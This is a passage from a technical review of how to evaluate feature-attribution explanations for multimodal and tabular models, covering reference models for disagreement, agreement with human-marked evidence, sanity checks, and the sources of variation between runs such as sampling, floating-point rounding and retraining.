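The Dirichlet model randomises how much of a fixed total $T$ each of $d$ features receives. A fixed group of $r$ important features gets a share $\rho$ on average, and the others divide the rest. The concentration $\kappa$ controls how closely each draw follows these averages. Let $w_i$ be the average share of feature $i$, which is $\rho/r$ for an important feature and $(1-\rho)/(d-r)$ for any other. The root-mean-square distance between two independent draws is then

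$$T\sqrt{\frac{2}{\kappa+1}\Big(1 - \sum_i w_i^2\Big)}.$$

This value is the reference for Euclidean distance. Hwang and colleagues set $T = 0.4$ and $r$ to a third of the number of features, rounded down. They varied $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15. For ten features, this gives a range of 0.125 to 0.214.

The scores in the ten-unit example add up to 1, and with $T = 1$ the range is 0.31 to 0.53. The distance between the two explanations is 0.07, far below that range, even though they share none of their top three units.

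Using the same total for every input makes the reference hard to exceed when scores are small. If the absolute scores of two explanations each add up to 0.05, their distance can't be more than 0.10, however much they disagree. This may be one reason Euclidean distance almost never exceeded the reference in Hwang and colleagues' repeated runs, while the rank metrics often did.

The Mallows model randomises the order of the features and ignores their scores. It starts from a central ranking $\pi_0$ and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs they reverse:

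$$P(\pi) \propto q^{\,\text{number of reversed pairs}}.$$

At $q = 0$ the ranking never changes, and as $q$ approaches 1 all rankings become equally likely. With three features and $q = 0.4$, the probability is 0.46 for the central ranking, 0.18 for each ranking with one reversed pair, 0.07 for each with two, and 0.03 for the full reversal. Two rankings drawn from the same centre have different top features 51% of the time.

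For each of $q = 0.3$, 0.4 and 0.5, Hwang and colleagues drew 20,000 pairs of rankings and computed the average top-3 Jaccard distance, $1 - J_3$, and the average $1 - \text{RBO}$. For each measure, the three averages form a band, and the lowest is the threshold. They state that the band is not a confidence interval and that exceeding it does not establish statistical significance.

The top-3 distance, for example, can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. For ten features at $q = 0.3$, its average under the Mallows model, which serves as the threshold, is about 0.30, so two explanations exceed it whenever their top three features differ. Two draws from the reference model exceed it 57% of the time, whereas in a significance test at the usual 5% level they would do so at most 5% of the time.

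Whether a disagreement looks large also depends on the reference point. Two top-three sets that share two features have a distance of 0.5, which is above the Mallows threshold but well below the average distance of 0.80 between random sets.

Hwang and colleagues also chose values of $q$ around 0.4 because these matched the variation they had observed, so the reference is not independent of the data. A test would need to fix the model in advance and calculate the share of its draws that lie at least as far apart as the observed explanations. It would also need to account for pairs that share a run, since five runs give ten pairs but only five independent explanations.

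## Checking explanations against human-marked evidence and known causes

In many datasets, people have marked the evidence for the correct answer, such as the relevant seconds of a video or region of an X-ray. Researchers often score an explanation by how much it overlaps with these marks, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A stronger check uses cases where the researcher knows what caused the output.

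### Agreement with people and effect on the model

Yan and colleagues could compare the two kinds of evidence because annotators had marked the relevant seconds or quotes for their video and document questions. The table shows how well each ranking for Qwen2.5-Omni matched these marks, measured by AUROC (the chance that a marked unit outranks an unmarked one) and hit rate (how often the top unit is marked).

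| Ranking | Video: AUROC | Video: hit rate | Documents: AUROC | Documents: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| ContextCite | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| OmniTrace | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| OmniTrace-trained | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Embedding similarity has a higher AUROC than leave-one-out on both kinds of input, although it doesn't use the model's internals and had only about half of leave-one-out's lift in the replay test. It scores content by how closely it resembles the answer, and annotators also look for content that resembles the answer. A method can therefore agree with people without any information about what the model used.

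OmniTrace had the highest AUROC on video (0.64, against 0.55 for leave-one-out), but its lift was clearly higher than leave-one-out's only when the test hid half of the video. The two agreement metrics also conflict. Attention found the right part of a video but not the right second, since the second OmniTrace scored highest was a marked one in 23% of cases, barely more than the 22% expected by chance.

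On documents, some of OmniTrace's agreement could come from its preference for large quotes, because the marked quotes also tended to be large (the rank correlation between being marked and size was 0.25). This probably explains little of its lead, since OmniTrace-trained has almost no size bias and its AUROC is only 0.01 lower.

Annotators also mark the evidence for the correct answer, which may differ from the answer the model gave and the explanation is meant to explain. Qwen2.5-Omni answered only 24% of the document questions fully correctly. When the model was right, OmniTrace's top quote was a marked one 90% of the time, compared with 70% over all questions. When the model is wrong, a map that differs from the annotators' marks may be showing the source of the error.

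Yan and colleagues also hid the marked units and replayed the response. The table compares the marked units' lift with that of OmniTrace's top-ranked units, in nats per token.

| Model | Video: marked | Video: OmniTrace | Documents: marked | Documents: OmniTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.211 | 0.348 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.334 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.267 | 0.316 |

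Annotators marked about 19% of the quotes, or nearly three out of 15, while OmniTrace selected two, so each selection's lift is measured against random sets of the same size. On both Qwen models, OmniTrace's two quotes still mattered more than the marked ones. On MiniCPM-o, the marked quotes had three times the lift of OmniTrace's, but the two quotes chosen by leave-one-out had an even larger lift (0.451). The marked quotes did not matter most on any model.

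Agreement and faithfulness can still improve together. Fitting OmniTrace's head weights to MiniCPM-o's ablation data, without human marks, raised the lift on documents. It also raised the F1 between the labelled and the marked quotes from 0.26 to 0.56. Low agreement is therefore a reason to examine a method more closely, but it can't show whether the method or the model departed from the marked evidence.

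### Evidence that the model cites

A model's own citations are another possible reference, but they can miss both the inputs that affected its response and the evidence that annotators marked. Qwen2.5-Omni's citations mattered less to its audio and document responses than OmniTrace's selections did, and they also matched the annotators' marks less well. The citations had an F1 of 0.22 on documents and 0.10 on video, compared with 0.48 and 0.20 for OmniTrace's labels. On document questions that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly, F1 was 0.39 for its citations and 0.61 for OmniTrace.

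The two larger or newer models cited their sources more often, but this didn't make their audio citations reliable. The cited spans had a lift of 0.064 on MiniCPM-o and 0.127 on Qwen3-Omni, while the same number of seconds chosen by OmniTrace had lifts of 0.098 and 0.152. MiniCPM-o did much better on documents, where hiding the quotes it cited for a sentence lowered that sentence's log-probability by 0.907 nats per token more than hiding random quotes did. It also gave a valid citation in 90% of its document responses but only 51% of its audio responses. The reliability of a citation therefore depends on both the model and the kind of input, and measuring it requires a removal test.

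### Correct answers without the marked evidence

On long videos, models often answer correctly without using the marked interval. AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, studied an agent that selects stretches of a long video, has a vision model describe them in text, and answers from the descriptions. They scrambled the selected frames until the objects were unrecognisable, reran the description and answering steps, and recorded whether the answer changed. As a control, they also reran these steps with intact frames, because the descriptions vary from run to run.

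The answer changed in 64% of runs with scrambled frames and 35% of runs with intact ones. This difference of 29 percentage points shows that the agent depended on its frames overall. But 293 of its 568 correct answers came from frames entirely outside the interval annotators marked. The next table gives the difference between the two rates for each group of questions.

| | Selected frames overlap the marked interval | No overlap |
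|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.45 (275 questions) | 0.33 (293 questions) |
| Wrong answers | 0.19 (245 questions) | 0.24 (436 questions) |

Even without overlap, scrambling the frames made a correct answer 33 percentage points more likely to change. The agent was apparently using unmarked frames, perhaps because a long video shows the same thing more than once. Some of the effect may also come from how strange scrambled frames look, which the control with intact frames doesn't correct for. Across all questions, the sensitivity score separated overlapping from non-overlapping frames with an AUROC of only 0.53, and the interval included 0.50. AlHamidi and colleagues therefore advise against using the score to judge whether an agent found the right part of a video.

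A small, preliminary study reports a similar mismatch inside the part of the model that processes images. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, corrupted an image, restored the internal state of one image token at a time, and measured how much of the original match between image and text this recovered. In CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the marked object was 0.06 over 100 examples. In six other models, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

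Their overlap measure makes this result hard to interpret. They computed the IoU between one image patch and the whole box around the object, which is low even for a patch that lies entirely inside a large box. One influential token had an IoU of 0.049, and a patch fully inside a box 20 times its size would score 0.05. The fraction of each patch that lies inside the box would be a clearer measure. Tokens also exchange information in the encoder's layers, so a token from the background may carry information about the object.

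### Randomising the model's weights

Researchers can avoid relying on human marks by changing the model in a known way. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. The random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that depends on this learning should change. The team compared the maps by eye and with measures such as rank correlation and SSIM.

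Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced similar maps even after the higher layers had lost their trained weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. The result became influential because it showed that a sharp, convincing heatmap could contain little information about the classifier's decision.

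Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of tasks had confounded the test's results. For example, if an image shows a digit on an empty background, a heatmap has little to highlight except the digit, whatever the model's weights are. In their experiments on simple custom tasks, some of the earlier conclusions appeared to come from the tasks rather than the explanation methods.

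*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) showed that uninformative noise maps easily get high scores on weight-randomisation tests, because two unrelated noise maps are about as different as maps can be. The paper also found that a method can have a good reason to give similar maps after the upper layers are randomised, since the lower layers stay intact and features that are strongly active there are still likely to contribute strongly to the output. Methods therefore ranked differently on this test than on tests of their effect on the model's output. Weight randomisation can detect methods whose maps don't depend on the model, but it is a poor way to rank the remaining methods.

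### Chest X-rays with a verified region

The randomisation test shows that a map should change, but not where it should point. For that, one needs an input in which a known region caused the answer. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, took X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around abnormal findings and asked models whether each finding was present. They kept only the cases that passed three steps:

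1. The model answers the question correctly.
2. RadEdit, an image-editing model, repaints the marked region without the finding, and the model changes its answer.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the region, once with the instruction to show no such finding and once to show no abnormality, and the model gives its original answer both times.

The questions came from three public collections: 1,405 from ImaGenome, 2,108 from VinDr-CXR and 2,657 from PadChest-GR. Xiong and colleagues put them to six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: two versions each of Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and the medically trained MedGemma. Each model answered each question once with a plain yes or no and once after reasoning step by step. Of the 74,040 combinations of question, model and answering mode, 3,940 (5.3%) passed all three steps.

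The low rate shows that a correct answer is little evidence of how the model reached it. When reasoning step by step, Gemma3-4B answered 92% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 5% of those correct answers passed the two editing steps. Every question was about a finding that was present, so a model that tends to answer yes would do well without examining the region. When giving plain answers, MedGemma-4B was correct on 58% of the questions, and 34% of those correct answers passed.

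Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 existing attribution methods and their own, MedFocus. They turned each heatmap into boxes and compared these with the experts' boxes. The table gives the IoU and precision, in percent, for some of the methods on the cases with plain answers. Precision is the share of the selected area that lies in the experts' boxes. Occlusion hides one small square at a time, and RISE hides random sets of squares.

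| Method | ImaGenome: IoU | ImaGenome: precision | VinDr-CXR: IoU | VinDr-CXR: precision | PadChest-GR: IoU | PadChest-GR: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 12.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 9.4 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 33.9 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 50.4 | 10.1 | 14.2 | 16.8 | 33.8 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 13.6 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 44.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
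| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 33.0 | 41.1 |

Gradient-weighted attention had the highest IoU of the existing methods on two of the three collections. However, its boxes contained essentially all of the marked area every time, and its IoU equaled its precision, so it was apparently selecting almost the whole image. Its average IoU across the three collections, weighted by the number of cases, was about 26%. Xiong and colleagues tuned the thresholds of three other methods, including occlusion and integrated gradients, and their average IoUs rose from 13–20% to 25–26%, which is no better than selecting almost the whole image.

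Some of these methods do better on precision. On ImaGenome, 60% of the area that occlusion selected was in the marked region, compared with 39% when nearly the whole image is selected. On the other two collections, occlusion had higher precision than MedFocus. The original thresholds kept only the top tenth of each map's nonzero values, and a map that selects a tenth of the image has an IoU of at most 0.26 with a box that covers 39% of it. The filter does not show that the model used every part of the box, so a small map may be right and still have a low IoU. RISE also used only 64 random masks to score 784 squares.

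MedFocus blacks out one anatomical region at a time, such as the heart or the left lung, and replays the response. It selects the region, or left-right pair of regions, whose removal lowers the response's log-probability most. A version that used RadEdit, the benchmark's editing tool, instead of black boxes did worse (an average IoU of 32% instead of 38%), so sharing that tool doesn't explain MedFocus's lead. MedFocus does have the advantage of knowing the anatomy, though. On the ImaGenome cases with plain answers, it selected the left lung 75% of the time and the right lung 74%, so it must have selected both in nearly half of the cases. A control that always selected both lungs would show how much of its score comes from the location of common findings.

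The filter also leaves out many of the cases where explanations are hardest to judge. It drops every wrong answer. If the marked region and something outside it are each enough for the answer, repainting the region doesn't change the answer, and the case fails step 2. If the model needs both, repainting the background can change the answer, so the case may fail step 3. Xiong and colleagues note that the filter may exclude findings that depend on the whole image, such as an enlarged heart, which doctors recognise by comparing its width with that of the chest. In the remaining cases, the model needs the marked region but may still use other evidence.

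### Sound from one event, pictures from another

For models that process sound and video, one can create a known cause by combining the frames of one clip with the sound of another. Suppose the sound of a barking dog replaces the whistle in the kitchen clip, while the frames stay the same. If the model's caption contains the word "barking", the evidence for that word almost certainly came from the sound. Nothing in the frames suggests barking, whereas the steam could have led the model to mention the whistle.

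*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* used this design to test its logit-tracing method, MALT. The paper paired 25 clips with 25 others that showed a different kind of event, such as a crying baby with a motorcycle, and swapped their soundtracks to make 50 mismatched ten-second clips. Each model captioned the clips, and the paper then matched the words to the event seen or the event heard. The table shows the average contributions, in logits, to words for the heard event.

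| Model | Captions mentioning the heard event | Words | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 28 of 50 | 43 | 5.90 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 26 of 50 | 35 | 5.04 | 0.09 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1 | 16 of 50 | 26 | 7.65 | −0.49 |
| Ola-7B | 27 of 46 | 39 | 4.46 | −0.04 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 30 of 48 | 42 | 5.94 | −0.17 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 14 of 50 | 20 | 16.94 | 10.40 |

In all six models, audio contributed more than video to these words. Video contributed more to words about the event in the pictures. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, for example, video contributed 8.32 to those words and audio 0.19. With the original soundtracks, video had contributed an average of 6.06 to the same model's event words and audio 1.98, because the sound and pictures were of the same event.

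The other three models mentioned the heard event too rarely to test. MiniCPM-o 2.6 produced three words referring to it, and the two versions of video-SALMONN 2 Pro produced two and three, all below the paper's minimum of five. In both versions of video-SALMONN, video contributed more than audio to these few words. That is too little data to count against MALT, but the positive result covers only models that use the soundtrack often enough to mention the heard event regularly.

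Other methods pass too. On Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, MALT, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit (another method that traces a logit back to the input) all gave audio the higher score for every heard word. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, AttnLRP did so for all 20 words, MALT for 18 and ALTI-Logit for 16. MALT had only matched chance on MiniCPM-o in the removal test. The swaps may be the fairer test, because silence and black frames disturb this model in ways that a real soundtrack may not. But they are also easier, because the two events have nothing in common.

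The swaps test only whether a method identifies the right modality, so a map could put all its weight on the wrong second of sound and still pass. Adding the bark to a single second of an otherwise quiet soundtrack would make the test more precise, since a faithful map should then give that second the most weight for the word "barking".

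## Why explanations differ between runs

Swapping a soundtrack or editing an X-ray tests one attribution map from one run, but repeating the run may produce a different map for the same clip and question. For example, an analyst might explain the model's answer about the kitchen clip twice and find that the highest-scoring second of the clip moves from the whistle to an earlier shot of the stove. The table lists five possible reasons for such a change, the methods each one affects, and what the analyst can hold fixed to rule it out.

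| What changed | Attention mass | Leave-one-out | ContextCite, sampled Shapley values | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words of the response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Replay one saved response |
| Rounding in the arithmetic | Usually slightly | Usually slightly | Usually slightly | Keep hardware, software, precision and batch size the same |
| Random masks or background data | No | No | Yes | Reuse the same masks and data |
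| The analyst's settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Choose them in advance |
| The trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Use one set of trained weights |

Neither attention mass nor MALT adds any randomness of its own. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a forward pass as a sequence of numerical operations that gives the same result whenever the tokens, weights, input shapes and numerical conditions are the same. Training often switches off random parts of the network, but software normally disables this during generation. A single-pass explanation of a saved response should therefore be identical every time on the same setup. OmniTrace-trained is a partial exception because it learns its head weights from random ablations, and new ablations could lead to different weights. Once the weights are learned, its scores are repeatable.

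### Different words

Many models sample their words. In the earlier example, "kettle", "phone" and "dog" had probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "kettle" if the number is below 0.867, "phone" if it is between 0.867 and 0.984, and "dog" otherwise. Two runs with separate draws pick different words 23% of the time. If a response had 20 tokens, all as uncertain as this one, two runs would produce the same response about 0.5% of the time.

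Each map explains its own response, so if two responses both name the kettle but mention different evidence for it, their maps should differ. Saving a single response and replaying it in every run removes this source of variation. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* applies MALT this way. Six of its nine models always took the most probable token, and the other three sampled with a fixed seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws.

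A fixed seed makes the captions repeatable, but they may not be typical of the model. MiniCPM-o 4.5, one of the three models that sampled their output, mentioned the heard event in 14 of its 50 captions for clips with swapped soundtracks, and another seed might have produced a different number. Finding out what a model usually relies on would require generating several responses per clip and explaining each one separately.

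A fixed seed controls only the sampling step. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a system may retrieve different documents, receive different results from a tool, or run on a newer version of the model even when the user's question stays the same. The analyst should therefore save the complete input along with the response.

### Different rounding

Even a model that always takes the most probable token can produce different text on different runs, because computers round the result of each addition. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight binary digits of precision. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it to 256. The order of the additions therefore matters:

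$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

A matrix multiplication adds up many products, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits the work among thousands of threads. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (Yashwanth, 2025) reports that the same routine always gives exactly the same result for the same input. But the software chooses a routine partly by batch size, the number of inputs processed together, and different routines add the products in different orders. On a shared server, other people's requests can therefore change how the results of one's own request are rounded.

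Yashwanth multiplied random vectors by random matrices, processing each vector once alone and once in a batch of 16. In bfloat16, the two results typically differed by about 0.0012. The same one of the 1,024 outputs was largest both times in all 10,000 trials, whereas independent rounding errors would have changed which output was largest in about 1.4% of them. Each trial tested a single multiplication, but a language model chains together hundreds, so the result doesn't show that rounding leaves a model's words unchanged.

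In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in complete language models. They ran ten general-knowledge questions 50 times, each alongside 1, 3, 7 or 15 other questions, on four models and four types of GPU. For each position in the response, they recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. The gap between the highest and lowest values over the 50 runs was under 0.01% for about 90% of these tokens, and it reached 5% for about 1%.

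The 1% figure understates the effect on uncertain words. About nine in ten of the recorded tokens had a probability below 0.1, and their probabilities barely changed. The large gaps occurred mainly among tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so the share of tokens in that range with large gaps was probably closer to one in ten. The variation grew with batch size but was similar across the models and GPUs.

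Fu and colleagues trace this pattern to the softmax function. Rounding changed the logits by similar amounts at all probabilities, but the same change in a logit has a different effect on a probable token than on an uncertain one. For a small change $\delta z$ in a token's logit,

$$\delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta z, \qquad \delta \log p \approx (1-p)\,\delta z.$$

If $\delta z = 0.1$, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.025, while probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 change by only 0.001. On the log scale, however, the 0.01 probability changes by 0.099 and the 0.99 probability by 0.001. Removal tests use log-probabilities, and hiding the evidence can make some tokens very improbable. Rounding can therefore shift those tokens' log-probabilities even when their probabilities barely change.

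The effect of rounding on a drop also depends on response length. If rounding raises one token's probability from 0.50 to 0.55, its log-probability rises by 0.095. That adds 0.001 to the average for a 100-token response but 0.048 to the average for a two-token answer, which is three times OmniTrace's average lift on video. The analyst can limit this error by using the same batch size for both replays and placeholders of the same length, which keep the input shape the same.

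Rounding also explains why Yan and colleagues' replay failed to reproduce some of Qwen2.5-Omni's tokens. In bfloat16, the replay ranked the generated token first at 88% of positions on video, 86% on audio and 81% on documents, compared with 97–98% for MiniCPM-o 4.5. When they generated a sample of audio responses in 32-bit precision instead, the replay agreed at every position. Replaying the 16-bit responses gave the same values in 16-bit and 32-bit precision, so they concluded that the errors arose during generation rather than in the replay.

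OmniTrace reads attention weights during generation. Recomputing them in a replay, as MALT does for its own scores, might produce a slightly different map on Qwen2.5-Omni. The agreement figures compare tokens, so they don't measure the size of that difference.

Rounding can also change an explanation by changing the response. If "kettle" has a logit of 5.000 and "teapot" 4.999, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order, and the model then generates all later words after a different word. If the response is saved and reused, rounding should usually change the scores only slightly, but a ranked list can exaggerate these changes. Two one-second segments with scores of 0.0501 and 0.0499 may swap places, which changes the selected evidence if the cutoff falls between them. Rerunning the explanation in 32-bit precision is a simple check, although it doubles the memory the model needs.

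### Different masks or background data

Leave-one-out involves no random choice, but ContextCite's scores depend on which random masks it draws. Yan and colleagues used 32 masks per question, and their average video had 46 units, so for a video of that length ContextCite had fewer measurements than scores to estimate. It handles this by fitting the scores with Lasso, which sets many of them to zero. If two neighbouring seconds show the same scene, the choice of masks may determine which one gets the higher score.

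Reusing the same masks makes the scores repeatable but not more accurate. Drawing new masks while keeping the response and the model fixed shows how much the scores vary with the choice of masks. Using more masks reduces this variation, but slowly, because halving the random error of an average takes four times as many measurements.

SHAP has a further source of randomness when it fills in missing features from a background sample. Let $x_S$ be the features that remain visible and let $Z$ be a row drawn at random from the background data $D$. The payoff of the set $S$ is the average prediction

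$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D}\big[f(x_S, Z_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

To hide a loan applicant's savings, for example, SHAP can substitute the savings of 100 other applicants and average the model's predictions. A different sample of 100 gives a slightly different average. An explanation of a video would vary in the same way if the audio were replaced with samples from other videos. Using silence instead removes this source of variation, but repeated runs with silence don't show how the scores depend on that choice.

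Hwang and colleagues' experiments show how to separate the effects of sampling background rows and sampling feature subsets. Their Diabetes dataset has eight features, so the explainer could evaluate all 256 subsets, and only the choice of background rows varied. When they used all 313 training rows as the background, disagreement between runs fell to about zero. Their German Credit dataset has 16 features, and the explainer evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets. With all 790 training rows as the background, two runs with a neural network still disagreed about the top three features in roughly 9–13% of comparisons. The random choice of subsets is the likely cause, because the background no longer varied.

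### Different settings

An analyst's settings, such as unit length, can change a map even without any randomness. Yan and colleagues merged their one-second units into longer ones, and the table gives the overlap (IoU) between the top 20% of each clip before and after merging.

| Unit length | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 4 seconds | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Random selections overlapped by 0.15 on video. Two equally long selections share 75% of their time at an IoU of 0.60 and 67% at 0.50. Some of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose the four top-ranked seconds of the kitchen clip are 3, 7, 12 and 13. With four-second units, the same budget allows only one block, and the best choice, from 12 to 16 seconds, contains only two of the four, so the IoU is 0.33.

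The choice of layers also affects the explanation. When Yan and colleagues read only the last layer of Qwen3-Omni instead of the last third of its layers, the lift fell from 0.033 to 0.008 on video and from 0.112 to 0.045 on audio. Both versions are repeatable, but the evidence they identify differs greatly in its importance to the model.

MALT has a different kind of setting, the fraction $\lambda$, which determines how it divides products inside the MLP. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* recomputed the shares for five values of $\lambda$, keeping the captions fixed. The table shows what percentage of the logit each component contributed for words that name the source of a sound. The three numbers in each cell are for $\lambda = 0$, 0.5 and 1.

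| Model | Video | Audio | Earlier caption words | $C_K$ (no source in the clip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 34, 41, 48 | 4, 5, 5 | 2, 7, 16 | 53, 38, 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 29, 33, 45 | 4, 5, 7 | −17, −5, 14 | 73, 58, 26 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1 | 28, 29, 39 | 9, 10, 12 | −24, −12, 1 | 79, 65, 36 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 38, 39, 39 | 0, 0, 0 | 30, 28, 25 | 16, 18, 24 |

In the larger Qwen model, the earlier caption words contributed negatively to the chosen word at $\lambda = 0$ and positively at $\lambda = 1$. The comparison between audio and video was much steadier. The share of words for which audio contributed more changed by at most eight percentage points in any model.

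Further runs with the same settings can't reveal this kind of variation. The analyst has to choose a few reasonable settings, repeat the analysis with each, and report which conclusions hold for all of them.

### Different trained models

Two models can have the same design, training data and accuracy but different weights, because training starts from random numbers and processes the examples in random order. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects explanations of speech models. They fine-tuned nine copies of wav2vec2, a pretrained speech model, with different random seeds to recognise a speaker's gender, a speaker's identity, or the intent of a spoken command. All nine started from the same pretrained weights and reached at least 99% accuracy on every task.

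For each of the 36 pairs of copies, Shen and colleagues measured how much the two explanations overlapped in the top-ranked 20% of the input. Random scores would give an overlap of about 20%. When they scored the input at high resolution, typical overlap was below 60% for most combinations of method, task and input format. Integrated gradients generally did best, and LIME was barely above chance in most cases.

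Averaging the scores over whole words still left agreement on the intent tasks below 60%. Removing whole words from the recording and measuring the effect directly gave much higher agreement. Hiding the word "lights" in a command removes a specific clue, but hiding 10 milliseconds of it changes very little, so small differences between the copies can decide the ranking. For gender and identity, no method was consistently reliable, probably because the clues are spread over the whole recording.

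Copies of a model with the same training and nearly the same accuracy may still use different evidence. One copy might recognise a speaker by pitch and another by rhythm, and faithful maps would then differ. Shen and colleagues assume that such copies use the same evidence, so they expect a reliable method to give similar maps. But their copies disagreed on some difficult recordings. Where at least one copy made a mistake, agreement between their answers was 0.36 for gender and 0.68 for identity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

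A removal test could help separate real differences from noise. Suppose one copy of an audio-visual model relies on the steam and another on the whistle. If each copy's map has a higher lift on that copy than on the other, the maps reflect a difference between the copies. If both maps have the same lift on both copies, the difference between them may be noise, or the two sets of seconds may matter equally. LIME also uses random masks, so it needs to be repeated on a single copy to measure how much of its disagreement comes from the masks.

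### The dual-seed protocol

Hwang and colleagues use one seed for training the model and another for choosing the explainer's background data, so they can distinguish the effect of retraining from the effect of random sampling in the explainer. They first run the explainer on one trained model with five different seeds. Then they keep the explainer's seed fixed and train the model with five different seeds. Each set of five explanations gives ten pairs to compare.

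For a multimodal model, the protocol could look like this.

1. Save the input and one response, and replay that response in every run.
2. Fix the source units, placeholders, layers and other settings. Record the hardware, software, numerical precision and batch size.
3. Explain the response five times with the same model and different explainer seeds. Skip this step for methods without random choices.
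4. If retrained copies of the model are available, explain the same response once with each copy, using the same explainer seed.
5. Compare all pairs within each set, using the top-k overlap and the share of pairs with a different top-ranked unit.
6. For each unit, report the median score, the range, and the number of runs in which it was among the top k.
7. Separately, repeat one explanation at another batch size and in 32-bit precision to measure the effect of rounding.

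Replaying one response on retrained copies keeps the target the same, but some copies would not have written that response themselves, so the analyst should also record each copy's own answer. Running every combination of five model seeds and five explainer seeds would take 25 runs and show whether the explainer is less stable on some copies than on others. Hwang and colleagues did not run this full grid.

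### Results on tabular data

Hwang and colleagues tested SHAP on four tables of personal data. The figures below show how often two explanations of the same prediction by the same trained model disagreed. All are for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, with 100 random background rows.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Different top three | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 6% |
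| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 43% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about late loan payments, the five runs disagreed about the most important feature for 68% of people. Increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19%. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable, and for several models on this dataset they varied more than explanations of uncertain predictions. Hwang and colleagues suggest the scores were so close that small changes could reorder them.

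On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling the background did. On the two large ones, resampling had the larger effect. This is plausible because models trained on little data vary more, and the same 100 background rows are a much smaller fraction of a large dataset. The experiment doesn't isolate either cause.

One applicant in the German Credit data is an example of what reporting five runs adds. The model gave this person a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk.

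| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028–0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025–0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018–0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005–0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015–0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004–0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

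As an example of a stable core, Hwang and colleagues use the features that rank in the top three in at least four of five runs. This applicant had no such features, yet a single run would have presented three features as the main reasons for the decision. This applicant is unusual, since the typical applicant in the dataset had a stable core of three features.

Disagreement was also high on a set of heart measurements with many more features (278). The top feature differed in 34–38% of pairs and the top three in 78–84%. Multimodal inputs often have dozens or hundreds of units, so this test may be more relevant to them than the smaller tables. But it used a different dataset and a different version of the explainer, so the number of features may not be the reason for the disagreement.

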